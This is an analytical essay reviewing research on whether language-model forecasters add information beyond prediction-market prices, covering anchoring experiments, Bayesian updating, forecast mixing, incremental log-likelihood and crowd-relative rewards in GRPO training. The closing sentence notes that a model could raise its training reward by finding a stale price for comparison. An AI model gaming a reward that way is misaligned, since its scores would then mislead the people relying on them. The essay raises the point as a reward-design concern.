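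The agent could look up newer prices on the 170 of 200 questions that came from Polymarket and Manifold, using a tool that returned up to sixty days of prices, ending at the forecast date. This also complicates the price-hidden result. Murphy's setting removes the crowd forecast from the prompt, but the tool apparently stayed available, so the agent that missed by 13.0 points could have looked up the price on most questions.

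The agent doesn't seem to have benefited from the data tools. With web search but no data tools, it missed by 12.2 points, slightly less than with both. With the data tools but no search, it missed by 18.7 points, about twice the miss from submitting the freeze value. Murphy says the tools don't seem to add anything beyond web search, and suggests that the model may not know how to interpret the price history.

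A price in one line of the prompt helped Gemini a lot, but a tool that returned a series of prices didn't. The models in Afifi and colleagues' test, however, gained a lot from their price tools. It isn't clear why the results differ, but how a price is presented may matter as much as whether the model can get it.

The calibration step may have helped by correcting for a limit in the agent's instructions, which restrict its answers to between 5% and 95%. The agent therefore can't copy a price of 1%, which makes its raw forecasts too cautious on a benchmark with many unlikely events. Calibration can push them closer to zero, which would improve the score without any new insight into the questions.

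On ForecastBench as a whole, the agent did significantly beat its baseline, by 3.4 points on the Brier Index. Most of that gain came from dataset questions, which have no crowd forecast. For questions about temperatures at French weather stations, for example, Murphy bypasses the language model and counts how often past temperatures at that time of year exceeded the threshold. This is sensible engineering, but it doesn't show whether the agent can improve on a market.

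The AIA Forecaster takes a similar approach. Murphy describes it as searching in steps, each based on what the last one found, and then recalibrating its forecasts statistically. It fell short of the market consensus on heavily traded questions, so this kind of search isn't enough on its own to match a good price.

### Federal Reserve decisions

For some events, hiding the market price from a model would be difficult. News coverage of Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, for example, routinely reports the odds implied by financial markets.

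In July 2026 the *Financial Times* compared an AI system's forecasts of the Fed's rate decisions with those of the market and superforecasters. Good Judgment reports that the test covered past decisions from November 2024 onward, with controls to stop the system from using later information. The AI did about as well as the market. In explaining its forecast for the April 2026 meeting, the system wrote that it had relied heavily on market-based information.

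We would expect a tie if the system mostly repeated the market's odds. The admission doesn't prove that it did, but it means the tie can't count as evidence of independent forecasting. The sample is also small. The Fed's committee meets eight times a year, which gives only about fourteen decisions between November 2024 and July 2026, and markets usually predict most of them.

A useful follow-up would look at the decisions on which the system disagreed with the market. If there were hardly any, the test couldn't have shown that the system was better or worse.

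### Metaculus tournaments

Questions without a crowd forecast avoid much of this problem. Murphy also tested his agent on 113 questions from Metaculus's AI forecasting tournament for the second quarter of 2025, which he describes as having no crowd estimate. A model couldn't have copied a community prediction from that data set, although it might still have found the odds on a related question elsewhere. Murphy chose these questions partly to measure the value of search and reasoning without a strong price available.

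In the Metaculus Cup, bots and people forecast the same questions, so the meaning of a bot's ranking depends on whether it can see the community prediction and copy it. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's bots, which combined Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a news-search service, placed 33rd in the Spring 2026 Cup against a field of 1,130 people. The size of the field makes that rank look better than it was, because many of those people forecast only a few questions. Among the 54 who forecast more than three quarters of the questions, the bot was also 33rd.

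A bot that copied the community prediction would probably have done better than that, because an average of many forecasts usually beats most of the people who contributed to it. Such a bot should finish in the upper half of the regular forecasters. Metaculus's bots also finished in the lower half in the Summer 2025 and Fall 2025 Cups, which is mild evidence that they weren't simply copying the community prediction, whether or not they could see it.

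## Is following the crowd an error or sound reasoning?

Copying the community prediction would probably have improved the Metaculus bot's ranking, so copying can't always be a mistake. It is right when the forecaster knows nothing that the crowd doesn't. If the forecaster has additional information, Bayes' rule determines how far the forecast should move from the crowd's.

The rule is easiest to apply to odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A price of 0.60 means odds of 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. The right forecast is then

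odds of the event = odds from the price × likelihood ratio of the evidence that the price doesn't yet contain.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the event were going to happen than if it weren't. Suppose the model forecasting the early election finds a report that the governing party is booking campaign venues, and such a report is three times as likely if an election is coming as if one isn't. If traders haven't seen the report, the market's odds of 1.5 (a probability of 0.60) become 1.5 × 3 = 4.5, a probability of 4.5/5.5, or 0.82. If they have seen it, the price already reflects it, and the right forecast is still 0.60.

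A forecaster can err by copying the price when it has new evidence or by departing from the price when it has none. In this example, either error raises the expected Brier score by about 0.048 (lower is better).

A forecaster usually can't be sure whether traders have seen the report, so it should move a little from the market's 0.60 toward 0.82. If there is a 30% chance that traders missed the report, the best forecast is 0.3 × 0.82 + 0.7 × 0.60, or about 0.67. On average, that forecast scores 0.010 worse than one made knowing whether traders had seen the report. Copying the market scores 0.014 worse, and always moving to 0.82 scores 0.033 worse.

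Dates can help show whether a price already reflects a report. The ForecastBench price is about ten days old, so it can't reflect a report from last week, but it probably does reflect one from last month. The rule also assumes that the price fairly summarizes what traders knew. If political prices tend to be too close to 50%, a forecaster could improve on them without any news.

Traders usually know more than a language model does, which is a good general reason for the model to defer to the market price. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) saved the pages that four search services returned for 150 open prediction-market questions, then had language models forecast from those pages with the market price removed. Every model was less accurate than the market. Where the gap was wide, the paper attributed nearly three times as much of it to public information the models never received as to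 their misreading of what they did receive. The four services also returned largely different pages for the same question, so any one search gives a model a small and somewhat arbitrary sample of what traders could have read.

### GPT-4 and Claude 2 revise their forecasts

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of how well models use a crowd forecast. GPT-4 and Claude 2 each forecast 31 yes-or-no questions three times without seeing the crowd's number. The questions came from a Metaculus tournament that began in October 2023, and one was whether Hamas would lose control of Gaza before 2024. After each forecast, the model received the median human forecast and could revise its own. The prompt included a warning against giving the crowd too little or too much weight.

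Both models forecast more accurately after seeing the human median. GPT-4's Brier score fell from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15, improvements that Schoenegger and colleagues put at 17% to 28%. But a plain average of each model's first forecast and the human median was more accurate than the model's own revision, scoring 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 2.

The advantage of averaging is less certain than its p-values of 0.011 and 0.001 suggest. The tests treat each model's 93 forecasts as independent, but those forecasts cover only 31 outcomes. Schoenegger and colleagues also added this comparison after the ones they had planned. The comparison leaves out the human median on its own, which might have been more accurate than both methods.

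Schoenegger and colleagues also found that the models revised their forecasts more when they had started further from the crowd, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.87 between the initial gap and the size of the revision. They saw this as what theory predicts. However, a model that moved 60% of the way to the crowd on every question, regardless of its own evidence, would produce a correlation of 1. Sound updating should be less regular, because a forecaster with strong evidence of its own should sometimes barely move. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may simply have been doing what the prompt seemed to call for.

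### Why an average can beat the model's own update

In principle, a model that revises its own forecast after seeing the crowd's should be more accurate than a fixed average of the two. The model can stay close to its original forecast on questions where it has new evidence and move toward the crowd on the others, while the average uses the same weights for every question. If the average is still more accurate, the model is choosing the wrong forecasts to revise or revising by the wrong amount overall.

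Averaging also has a built-in advantage under the Brier score. If a share w of the weight goes to the price and the rest to the model, the mixture's Brier score is

w × (price's score) + (1 − w) × (model's score) − w(1 − w) × D,

where D is the average squared gap between the two forecasts. Take a price of 0.60 and a model forecast of 0.80 for an event that happens. Their scores are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10, but the average forecast of 0.70 scores 0.09.

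The last term is the reason to have a model forecast without seeing the price and to combine the two afterwards, outside the model. A model that sees the price first will probably move its forecast toward it, which makes D smaller and reduces the gain from combining them.

A model that scores worse than the market price can still help. According to the formula, giving it a little weight improves on the price alone whenever the gap between their scores is less than D. If the model's forecast were just the price plus random noise, the gap would equal D on average, and no mixture would help.

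Averaging has its own flaw because it underreacts to evidence that traders haven't seen. A blind forecaster who starts from even odds and finds only the report about campaign venues should forecast 0.75. Averaging that with the price gives 0.675, well below the correct 0.82 if traders haven't seen the report. But if there is a 30% chance that they haven't seen it, 0.675 is very close to the best forecast. A fixed average makes sense as a hedge for a forecaster who can't tell what traders know.

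*AIA Forecaster* contains more evidence that language models are poor at combining forecasts. Its developers asked a model to read several forecasts of the same event, weigh their merits and produce a final number. That number was substantially less accurate than the simple average of the forecasts, and the model's written reasoning showed that it gave too much weight to outlying forecasts. The developers got better results by having the model look for disagreements and run new searches to settle them.

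They also combined their system's forecasts with the market price, outside the model, on 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets. The system hadn't beaten the price by itself, but a mixture that gave it about a third of the weight did.

Tao and colleagues didn't find the same benefit. Their models never saw the market price, which should have given mixing its best chance to work, but two blends of model and market forecasts scored worse than the market alone (0.189 and 0.179, against 0.176). The second gap is too small to mean much with 144 settled questions. Still, the result suggests that a model may not improve on the market's forecast even when it forecasts without seeing the price.

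### Telling a model to treat the price as a prior

Another approach is to leave the price in the prompt and tell the model how to use it. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Future Language*, tried this on 856 Kalshi markets about whether a company would say a particular word on its next earnings call. They gave GPT-5.1 the previous quarter's call transcript and up to 100 news items, all from at least a week before the upcoming call.

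| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, no transcript, news or price | 0.264 |
| GPT-5.1, transcript and news | 0.199 |
| The same, with the price as plain context | 0.167 |
| The same, told to treat the price as a prior | 0.147 |
| Market price alone | 0.140 |
| 70% market price, 30% the forecast that treats it as a prior | 0.139 |

*Results from Kim and colleagues. Lower is better.*

When the market price was just another line in the prompt, the model's forecasts lost much of the price's accuracy. Telling the model to start from the price and revise it based on the text closed three quarters of the accuracy gap between the model and the market. This large improvement has two possible explanations. The instruction may have helped the model judge which evidence was new, or it may have made the model stay closer to the price on every question. Since the price was more accurate than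 the model, staying closer to it would have improved the score even if the model judged the evidence no better.

Kim and colleagues argue that the model helps most when the market price is near 50%. They looked at the 70 markets where the model's forecast and the price fell on opposite sides of 50%. For prices between 50% and 70%, the model was closer to the truth in 22 of 38 cases, which could easily be luck. For prices above 70%, the market was closer in 13 of 14 cases. Prices between 40% and 50% are also near the middle, but the published breakdown groups them with all lower prices, and the market was closer in 13 of the 18 cases in that group.

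The paper's illustration falls in that last group. The market price is 45%, and the model reads the transcript and news and raises its forecast to 80%. This increases the odds nearly fivefold, which would be right only if the text were nearly five times as likely when the company is going to say the word as when it isn't. But traders can read last quarter's transcript too. Unless they have overlooked something in it, the price already reflects most of that evidence, and the likelihood ratio should be close to 1.

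The mixture's gain over the market is tiny. Before rounding, the scores are 0.1392 and 0.1402, an improvement of 0.7%. It put about four more of the 856 markets on the correct side of 50%, and its calibration was slightly worse than the market's. The published scores imply that the model and the price typically differed by about 12 percentage points, so the mixture moved the price by less than 4. With moves of that size, the standard error of the gain would be roughly 0.0009 even if all 856 markets were independent. They came from only 70 calls, so the true uncertainty is probably larger, and the gain of 0.0010 could be chance. (The paper's text once gives the market's score as 0.1441, which would make the gain larger, but its tables give 0.1402.)

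The study also didn't test mixing the market price with the forecast based only on the transcript and news, which would have shown whether it is better to keep the price out of the prompt. Kim and colleagues instead mixed the price with the forecast of a model that had already seen it, so the price counted twice. The forecast made without the price scored much worse, but it was probably also more independent of the market.

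### Numbers that carry no information

The experiments so far gave models numbers that were at least somewhat informative. Researchers can supply an uninformative number to test whether models follow it anyway.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, studied small language models playing a game in which two firms repeatedly set prices. They trained some of the models by reinforcement learning, with profit as the reward. Then they added the line "Reference price: 1.34" to every prompt, without giving a source or a reason to use it. Each firm's cost was 1.00 and the competitive price was about 1.47, so a firm charging 1.34 gave up profit.

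| Model | First prices at exactly 1.34 | Median price with the line | Median price without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, untrained | 51% | 1.55 | 8.60 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a rival that copies its last price (3 runs) | 100% | 1.34 | 2.00 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained (6 runs) | 100% | 1.34 | 1.50 to 2.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, untrained | 25% | 1.32 | 7.98 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, trained (3 runs) | 0 to 18% | 1.17 to 1.57 | 1.50 to 1.89 |

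*Selected results from Tran and Yu. Each model plays against a copy of itself.*

Of the 19 trained versions of Qwen3-0.6B, 16 opened at the reference price at least 97% of the time, and 12 then kept it in at least 90% of periods. Training on profit had taught most of them to charge about 2.00, but one unexplained line giving the reference price was enough to override that. When Tran and Yu showed one of these models 1.70 instead, its median price was 1.69.

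The same number probably helped the untrained Qwen model. Without the line, the model charged 8.60 and earned about 13% of the competitive profit, so almost any sensible number would have been an improvement. The trained models were already earning more, so following the number could reduce their profit. A mediocre market price could likewise help a poor forecaster and hurt a good one.

A line labeled "Reference price" could reasonably look like a recommendation, unlike the wheel-of-fortune number in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. These models are also tiny by current standards, and the habit can change with training. In one run, Tran and Yu included the line throughout training, and the model settled near the competitive price, which is above the reference price. It stayed there when it played against a copy of itself. A model may learn to ignore a number if following it reduces its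 reward during training.

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, used a setup closer to the wheel of fortune in the classic anchoring experiment. For example, they told models that a slot machine had stopped on 114, then asked how much a pelican weighs. They asked each of 40 such questions 100 times with the irrelevant number and 100 times without it, and counted a question as anchored if the answers differed significantly and by more than 20% on average.

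By that measure, the irrelevant number affected answers to 67.5% of questions for Llama-3.2-1B, 35% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 13% for GPT-4o. For the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, the rates were 15% and 5%. These rates may be too high, because the measure counts a change in either direction, including away from the irrelevant number. Huang and colleagues also chose questions that the models were unlikely to know, which makes their answers easier to sway.

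All eleven models in the test date from 2025 or earlier, and the trend suggests that the strongest models of late 2026 would mostly ignore a slot machine's number. But models find it harder to ignore a number related to the question. When Huang and colleagues first asked whether the answer was higher or lower than some value, even the two reasoning models were anchored on about a third of the questions. A market price is much more like that value than like a slot machine's number. Asking models to think carefully slightly increased anchoring in both models that Huang and colleagues tried it on.

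*Anchors in the Machine* (2025) measures the probabilities that six open models assign to each possible answer, not just their final answers. These probabilities mostly shifted toward the anchor, but the size of the shift varied a lot between models. Confidence seems to explain some of the variation. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Owusu and Feldman that models can resist an anchor when they are confidently wrong, while unsure models give way even when they are right. This is relevant to forecasting because models should be unsure about forecasting questions.

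### Do models check the number before using it?

An anchoring experiment can't show whether a model recognizes a bad number and uses it anyway. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) tested recognition and use in separate trials. In one trial, a model judged whether a proposed answer was valid. In another, it received the same answer from an outside source and had to solve the problem. On logic problems, models adopted answers that they had correctly rejected at rates of 93% to 100%. So a model can follow a bad number even when it is able to recognize that the number is bad.

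Kawada and Kellis also measured how much of its original view a model keeps when an outside answer arrives. Bayes' rule gives the original odds full weight, which means raising them to an exponent of 1. On arithmetic problems, the models' exponents were between 0.20 and 0.65. With an exponent of 0.4, a model that began at 9 to 1 in favor of its own answer over the proposed one would act as though it had begun at about 2.4 to 1. The outside answer would then shift those odds further.

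*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar imbalance for advice of known accuracy. When the model couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify, while supporting advice changed it about 1.1 times as much. If models respond to market prices the same way, they would adjust too much when a price contradicts their own forecast.

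*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) finds that models also give more weight to an answer attributed to human experts than to the same answer attributed to other language models. That could be sensible, since a source's identity is evidence about its reliability. But it also means that a model might give more weight to a number because it is labeled "market price", regardless of how much trading produced it.

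These experiments differ from forecasting because most use questions with a known answer, while a forecaster has to estimate a probability. The experiments show that models often follow numbers without checking them, but a model could still have good reasons for following a market price.

Following the crowd is arguably sound reasoning, because crowd forecasts are usually better than the models' own and models usually improve when they see one. A person with no inside knowledge who looked up the market price and submitted it would be forecasting sensibly, even without examining the order book. Models could also reasonably learn to trust prices from training data in which published odds are mostly accurate.

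But a habit of following any plausible number would produce much the same results on these benchmarks, because the numbers they supply are mostly good. The two explanations differ when a price is stale or comes from a thin market. A competent forecaster would give such a price less weight, and a forecaster acting from habit wouldn't. Neither Schoenegger and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues deliberately varied the quality of the crowd's number, so their results fit both explanations. (A later section covers tests that alter the price.)

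Models often score worse than the price they were shown, whereas a model that simply followed the price would match it. Habit could still explain this if models are too ready to follow everything in the prompt, including news that traders have already read, because the articles would then pull the forecast away from the price. This would fit the ForecastBench results, where two models given the price did worse with news added, while GPT-4.5, without a search tool, stayed very close to the price. The comparison is loose because the models and questions differed.

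If that explanation is right, both errors occur because the model fails to account for whether its evidence is already reflected in the price. Hiding the price from the model and averaging the two forecasts afterward avoids relying on the model for that judgment, but someone still has to choose how much weight the price gets. A fixed weight of 70% on the price would have worked about as well as anything for Kim and colleagues. But in a market where a few trades can move the price a long way, that weight would pass 70% of any error those trades caused into the combined forecast.

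## Which statistics separate a copied forecast from one that adds information?

The weight a model's forecast deserves when combined with a market price depends on how much information the forecast adds. A forecast adds information if someone who already has the price could predict outcomes better by also using the forecast.

Most of the usual statistics don't separate a copied forecast from one that adds information. Suppose three forecasters see a market price of 60% on every question, and 60% of the events happen. An exact copier always answers 60%. A noisy copier adds or subtracts 10 points at random. An occasional expert answers 60% on 19 of every 20 questions, but learns the outcome of the twentieth and answers 0% or 100%.

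| Measure | Exact copier | Noisy copier | Occasional expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of forecasts within half a point of the price | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| Average distance from the price | 0 points | 10 points | 2.4 points |
| Price's Brier score minus the forecaster's | 0 | −0.010 | +0.012 |
| Incremental log-likelihood (explained below) | 0 | 0 | 0.034 |

*Expected values over many questions. Higher is better in the last two rows.*

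### Closeness to the price

Correlation with the price is the weakest measure of copying. GPT-4.5's correlation of 0.994 was weak evidence that it copied, because almost any competent forecaster's predictions correlate highly with the price when questions are nearly settled.

The share of forecasts within half a point of the price is better than the average distance from the price at detecting a model that submits the price unchanged. Average distance uses every forecast, so it also detects a model that moves most of the way to the price. But by both measures, the occasional expert looks more like a copier than the noisy copier does. Neither measure can distinguish copying from sensible updating, because copying and updating both bring a forecast closer to a good price.

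A model's disagreement with the market doesn't show that its forecast adds information. In *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026), ten models forecast 150 Kalshi markets at five points in each market's life, without seeing the prices. The correlation between a model's errors and the market's ranged from 0.19 to 0.41. Intellect-3 had the lowest correlation mostly because it made more errors than the market, and it was one of only three models that were less accurate than the market on questions priced near 50%.

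### Subtracting the price's score

Paleka and colleagues want benchmarks to measure a forecaster's edge over the crowd. The simplest measure of that edge is the crowd-relative reward introduced earlier. Unlike a raw Brier score (lower is better), it is zero when the forecaster scores the same as the crowd.

It can't change a ranking, though, when all forecasters answer the same questions:

average edge = price's Brier score − forecaster's Brier score.

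The price's score is the same for every forecaster, so ranking forecasters by edge gives the same order as ranking them by Brier score. Dividing by the price's score, as Lee and colleagues do, doesn't change the order either.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, a June 2026 preprint from Vaticinus Research, examines ForecastBench's July 2024 round, in which 130 combinations of model and prompt answered the market questions. The market price scored 0.069, better than all of them. The best entry, GPT-4o with the price in its prompt, scored 0.100, and 14 of the top 15 entries had the price in their prompts. Ranking the entries by edge gives the same order, so a leaderboard meant to show improvement on the market would have placed highest the models that worsened the price least.

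Subtraction does help when forecasters answer different questions, which is why ForecastBench uses it. But a statistical adjustment that estimates each question's difficulty directly would give the same ranking with or without the price. (A later section covers what the same subtraction does when it serves as a training reward.)

A forecast with a negative edge may still be useful. Lee and colleagues found 81 cases where Claude Opus 4.5 differed by more than 20 points from a market priced below 10% or above 90%. Claude was closer to the truth in only about 20% of them, and its Brier score was 72% worse than the market's.

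This result is less of a failure than it looks, because Claude could only be closer than the market when the unlikely outcome happened. Prices that extreme imply that this should happen less than 10% of the time, but it happened about twice as often. Claude's disagreement seems to have picked out overconfident markets, even though its own forecasts overshot. Moving those prices to about 20% would have beaten both Claude and the market. A simple edge would not have shown this pattern at all, though the pattern could still be luck, because the same market can appear up to five times in the 81 cases.

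### Regressing outcomes on both numbers

A more direct approach is to fit a statistical model that predicts outcomes from the price and the forecast together. It works on log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds of the event = a + b × (log-odds of the price) + c × (log-odds of the forecast).

If the price already contains all the useful information in the forecast, c should be zero. A positive c means that, among questions with the same price, the events the forecaster considers more likely happen more often. Economists have long used regressions like this to test whether one forecast makes another redundant.

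The coefficient c is least reliable for the models we suspect of copying, because their forecasts nearly coincide with the price. If the forecast and the price are identical, b = 1 with c = 0 fits the data as well as b = 0 with c = 1, or b = 5 with c = −4. If they differ on only a few questions, those questions determine c, and a couple of surprising outcomes can change it a lot. At a correlation of 0.994, the standard error of c would be about nine times what it would be for uncorrelated predictors.

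c isn't reliable for other models either. Vaticinus Research randomly split each round's questions in half and compared how the models ranked on each half. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.87 for Brier scores but only 0.22 for c. In the July 2024 round, c was distinguishable from zero for just 18% of the entries.

When the same models could see the price, c typically fell by 0.19. The preprint attributes the fall to the overlap between forecast and price, but the overlap it reports would raise the standard error by only about 11%. The fall could also mean that the models had stopped contributing their own information. Because c is already so noisy, the fall doesn't seem to support either explanation very strongly.

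### Incremental log-likelihood

Incremental log-likelihood avoids dividing the credit between b and c. The method is to fit the regression with the price alone, fit it again with the forecast added, and compare how much probability the two versions give to what actually happened:

incremental log-likelihood = (log-likelihood with both − log-likelihood with the price alone) / N,

where N is the number of questions and the log-likelihood is the sum of the natural logarithms of those probabilities. The unit is the nat. A gain of 0.01 nats means that adding the forecast raises the probability given to the actual outcomes by about 1%, on a geometric average. An exact copier gains nothing, however the regression splits the credit.

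A worthless forecast still appears to add a little information, because an extra predictor always improves the fit to the data used to estimate it. In a large sample, twice the total improvement from a worthless predictor follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, whose mean is 1. The expected gain per question is therefore 1/(2N), where N is the number of questions, and subtracting this from the measured gain corrects for it. The correction is 0.002 nats with 250 questions and 0.010 nats with 50.

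The correction matters on ForecastBench because recent rounds have about 40 to 100 resolved questions, compared with about 250 in earlier rounds. Without it, the newest models would look more informative only because there is less data on them.

The corrected measure doesn't penalize overconfidence, because the regression can shrink an exaggerated forecast. It would also reward a forecaster who was reliably wrong, because the regression would give that forecast a negative weight. With a split-half correlation of 0.09, the measure is too noisy to rank individual models, so Vaticinus Research uses it only for large groups.

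The measure can show that a forecast adds information, but a score of zero doesn't prove copying. A model will also score zero if its careful research turns up only what traders already know.

### Twenty-five rounds of ForecastBench

The preprint applies this measure to 370,972 market forecasts from 25 rounds between July 2024 and May 2026. The models range from GPT-3.5 to the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 series. Their forecasts added an average of 0.0046 nats before the correction and 0.0012 after it. Superforecasters added 0.091 nats in the one round with published human forecasts. Adding a typical model's forecast raised the probability given to the actual outcome by about 0.1%, compared with nearly 10% for a typical superforecaster's.

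Newer models did no better. The corrected average fell by about 0.004 nats a year, and models released in 2026 averaged −0.0024. I wouldn't read much into the decline. The true value can't be negative, because the regression can always give a useless forecast zero weight, so values below zero must come from noise or an imperfect correction. Over the same period, models have become more accurate when forecasting without the price, which is compatible with this result if they are mostly catching up on what traders already know.

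The July 2024 round also contains 46 matched pairs, from 17 base models, that differ only in whether the prompt included the price. Showing the price moved forecasts about 8 points closer to it and improved Brier scores by about 0.033 (medians across the base models). All 17 base models moved closer to the price and scored better. The information added barely changed, from 0.0008 to 0.0028 nats before correction. A worthless forecast would average about 0.002 on that many questions, so neither figure is good evidence that the models added anything, and the better scores seem to have come from the price.

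The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and Vaticinus Research develops forecasting systems, although it released its code and used public data. The human comparison is the weakest part because it rests on 23 superforecasters and 56 questions. When Vaticinus Research scored both groups on those same questions, the superforecasters led by 0.087 nats, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.177. The headline claim of a 75-fold gap is therefore very fragile, especially since it comes from dividing by a number close to zero.

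Some of the superforecasters' lead may also come from newer information. The preprint appears to use the freeze value as the market price, and the superforecasters had several more days to follow the news. Their median forecast beat that price by 0.044 Brier points. Dominus compared their forecasts with the due-date price on almost the same questions and found a lead of only 0.017. So more than half of the 0.044 lead might come from news that the due-date price also reflected.

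Most of the models had no search tool, so they could not find that news. Systems from outside teams, many of which can search or use other tools, added 0.0040 nats on average, more than the other models did (p = 0.04). But the difference disappears when the best round is excluded, and some of these systems search the live web, where they could find later information. The preprint is therefore good evidence that a model without search adds little to these prices, but much weaker evidence about models that can do research.

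### Cases where adding a model helped

The most practical test is to mix the model's forecast with the price and see whether the mixture scores better than the price alone. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), an early example, gave the crowd forecast four times the weight of the forecast from a system that retrieved news. The mixture improved the Brier score from 0.149 for the crowd alone to 0.146.

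The *AIA Forecaster* mixture mentioned earlier, with a third of the weight on the system, is a stronger result. Its Brier score on heavily traded markets was 0.106, against 0.111 for the market and 0.126 for the system. If the mixture is well calibrated, its gain in nats is at least twice its gain in Brier points, so the system added at least about 0.01 nats. That is far above the preprint's average for models, and the system searches extensively.

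*AIA Forecaster* gives a 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.47 for the system's weight, but this interval may be too narrow. The 1,610 questions come from only 322 markets, each used on five dates, so they provide less independent evidence than 1,610 separate markets would. If the bootstrap treated the questions as independent, the correct interval could be up to about twice as wide and might include zero.

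The other problem is that the comparison uses the raw price. The system's final step pushes its forecasts away from 50%. If the market's prices were too close to 50%, as political prices often are, mixing in more extreme forecasts would improve them without adding information about the events. Comparing the mixture with a recalibrated price would rule out this explanation.

On ForecastBench, the system scored 0.075 with the market price in its prompt and 0.085 without it. When the forecasts made with the price were mixed with the price itself, the best mixture gave the system 87% of the weight but scored 0.079, no better than the system alone. The price probably had little left to add because the forecasts already included it. With only 76 questions, the interval for the system's weight is also wide, from 42% to 100%.

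Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, do compare their mixture with a recalibrated crowd forecast. They also derive the most that mixing could gain, in Brier points:

best possible gain = M² / A,

where M is the average of (forecast − price) × (outcome − price), and A is the average of (forecast − price)². M is zero for the noisy copier, whose disagreements are as likely to point the wrong way as the right way. For the occasional expert, M and A are both 0.012, and so is the gain.

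Tiwari and colleagues tested four open models, two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family and two from Meta's Llama family, on 4,974 resolved questions. The models had no search and couldn't see the crowd forecast. The outside forecast used for comparison was the crowd's, except on about a tenth of the questions, where it was a statistical forecast. They estimated the weights for combining the forecasts from questions that had already resolved, with separate weights for each source. The best model alone scored 0.0946, about 25% worse than the recalibrated outside forecast's 0.0757. Yet adding the four models to the outside forecast improved its score to 0.0732, a gain of 0.0025 (95% interval 0.0014 to 0.0037).

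The gain was 0.0037 on Manifold and 0.0048 on INFER, a forecasting site, but only 0.0004 on Polymarket, where it wasn't distinguishable from zero. The models' combined weight fell from 0.20 on the questions with the least participation to 0.03 on those with the most, as we would expect if models can add less to the forecasts of busy markets.

This result is harder to reconcile with the preprint, because ForecastBench also uses questions from Manifold and INFER and most of its models couldn't search either. The results may differ partly because Tiwari and colleagues combine four models and tune the weights by source, while the preprint tests one forecast at a time. A simpler check with a single adjustment gained about 0.0010, closer to the preprint's figure.

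The models may also have known some of the outcomes. Tiwari and colleagues collected the forecasts after the events, requiring only that each model's stated knowledge cutoff was at least 31 days before the forecast date. Paleka and colleagues warn that stated cutoffs can be wrong by a few months. But leaked outcomes should have helped on Polymarket too, so the tiny gain there counts against leakage as the main explanation. On a later set of 1,173 questions that Tiwari and colleagues had set aside, the gain was similar at 0.0023, but its interval included zero.

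When the models were shown the crowd forecast, the best possible gain from mixing their forecasts with it fell by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. The preprint's matched pairs showed no such loss, perhaps because those models' forecasts added so little even without the crowd forecast in the prompt. If the loss is real, putting the price in the prompt can improve a model's own score while making its forecast less useful to someone who already has the price.

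## Does scoring a model against the crowd teach it to disagree well?

If showing a model the price makes its forecast less useful to people who already have the price, one response is to change the reward. A crowd-relative reward (the crowd's Brier score minus the model's) gives a model nothing for copying the crowd, but it mostly doesn't push the model to look for what the crowd has missed. The best forecast is the same as under the plain Brier score, and in GRPO, the training method that Afifi and colleagues used, including the crowd's score has no effect.

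### The best forecast stays the same

Let m be the price in the prompt, p the model's forecast, and q the probability of the event given everything in the context, including the price. Someone who reasoned perfectly from that context would forecast q. In the earlier formula for the expected Brier score, the q(1 − q) term is the same for the model and the price, so subtracting the model's score from the price's leaves

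expected reward = (m − q)² − (p − q)².

Only the last term depends on the forecast, and it is zero when p = q. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) uses the average of this reward as a benchmark score and proves that the score is proper.

Copying the price earns zero. If the price and q are both 0.60, zero is the highest possible expected score, and moving away from the price lowers the expected score by the square of the move, which is 0.0025 for five percentage points and 0.04 for twenty. If q is 0.65, copying scores 0.0025 less in expectation than forecasting q. These differences are the same under the plain Brier score, so it discourages copying just as much.

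When the market price is hidden, the model can't get a crowd-relative reward of zero by copying it, so a zero means something different than when the price is visible. In Afifi and colleagues' price-hidden test, the crowd scored 0.189 and the trained model 0.254, an average reward of −0.065. Some of that deficit may come from poor judgment. The rest comes from information that traders had and the model didn't, which even perfect reasoning couldn't make up for.

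### What GRPO does with the crowd's score

GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group of attempts at the same question. All the attempts share one price and one outcome, so the crowd's score is the same for each. Subtracting it shifts every reward and the average by the same amount, so the differences between each reward and the average don't change.

Suppose the price is 0.60, four attempts give different forecasts, and the event happens.

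| Forecast | Minus the Brier score | Crowd-relative reward | Difference from group average, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | −0.2025 | −0.0425 | −0.079 |
| 0.60 (copy) | −0.1600 | 0 | −0.037 |
| 0.70 | −0.0900 | 0.0700 | 0.033 |
| 0.80 | −0.0400 | 0.1200 | 0.083 |

GRPO trains on the last column, which is the same for both rewards. The copy earns zero, yet training makes it less likely, because the average attempt did better. If the event hadn't happened, training would have made copying more likely. So the special status of zero disappears as well. (This is the training version of the ranking equivalence from the previous section.)

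The crowd's score cancels only if every attempt at a question is compared with the same price. If the reward used whatever price each attempt happened to find, the crowd's score would differ between attempts, and a model could raise its reward by finding a stale price for the comparison.

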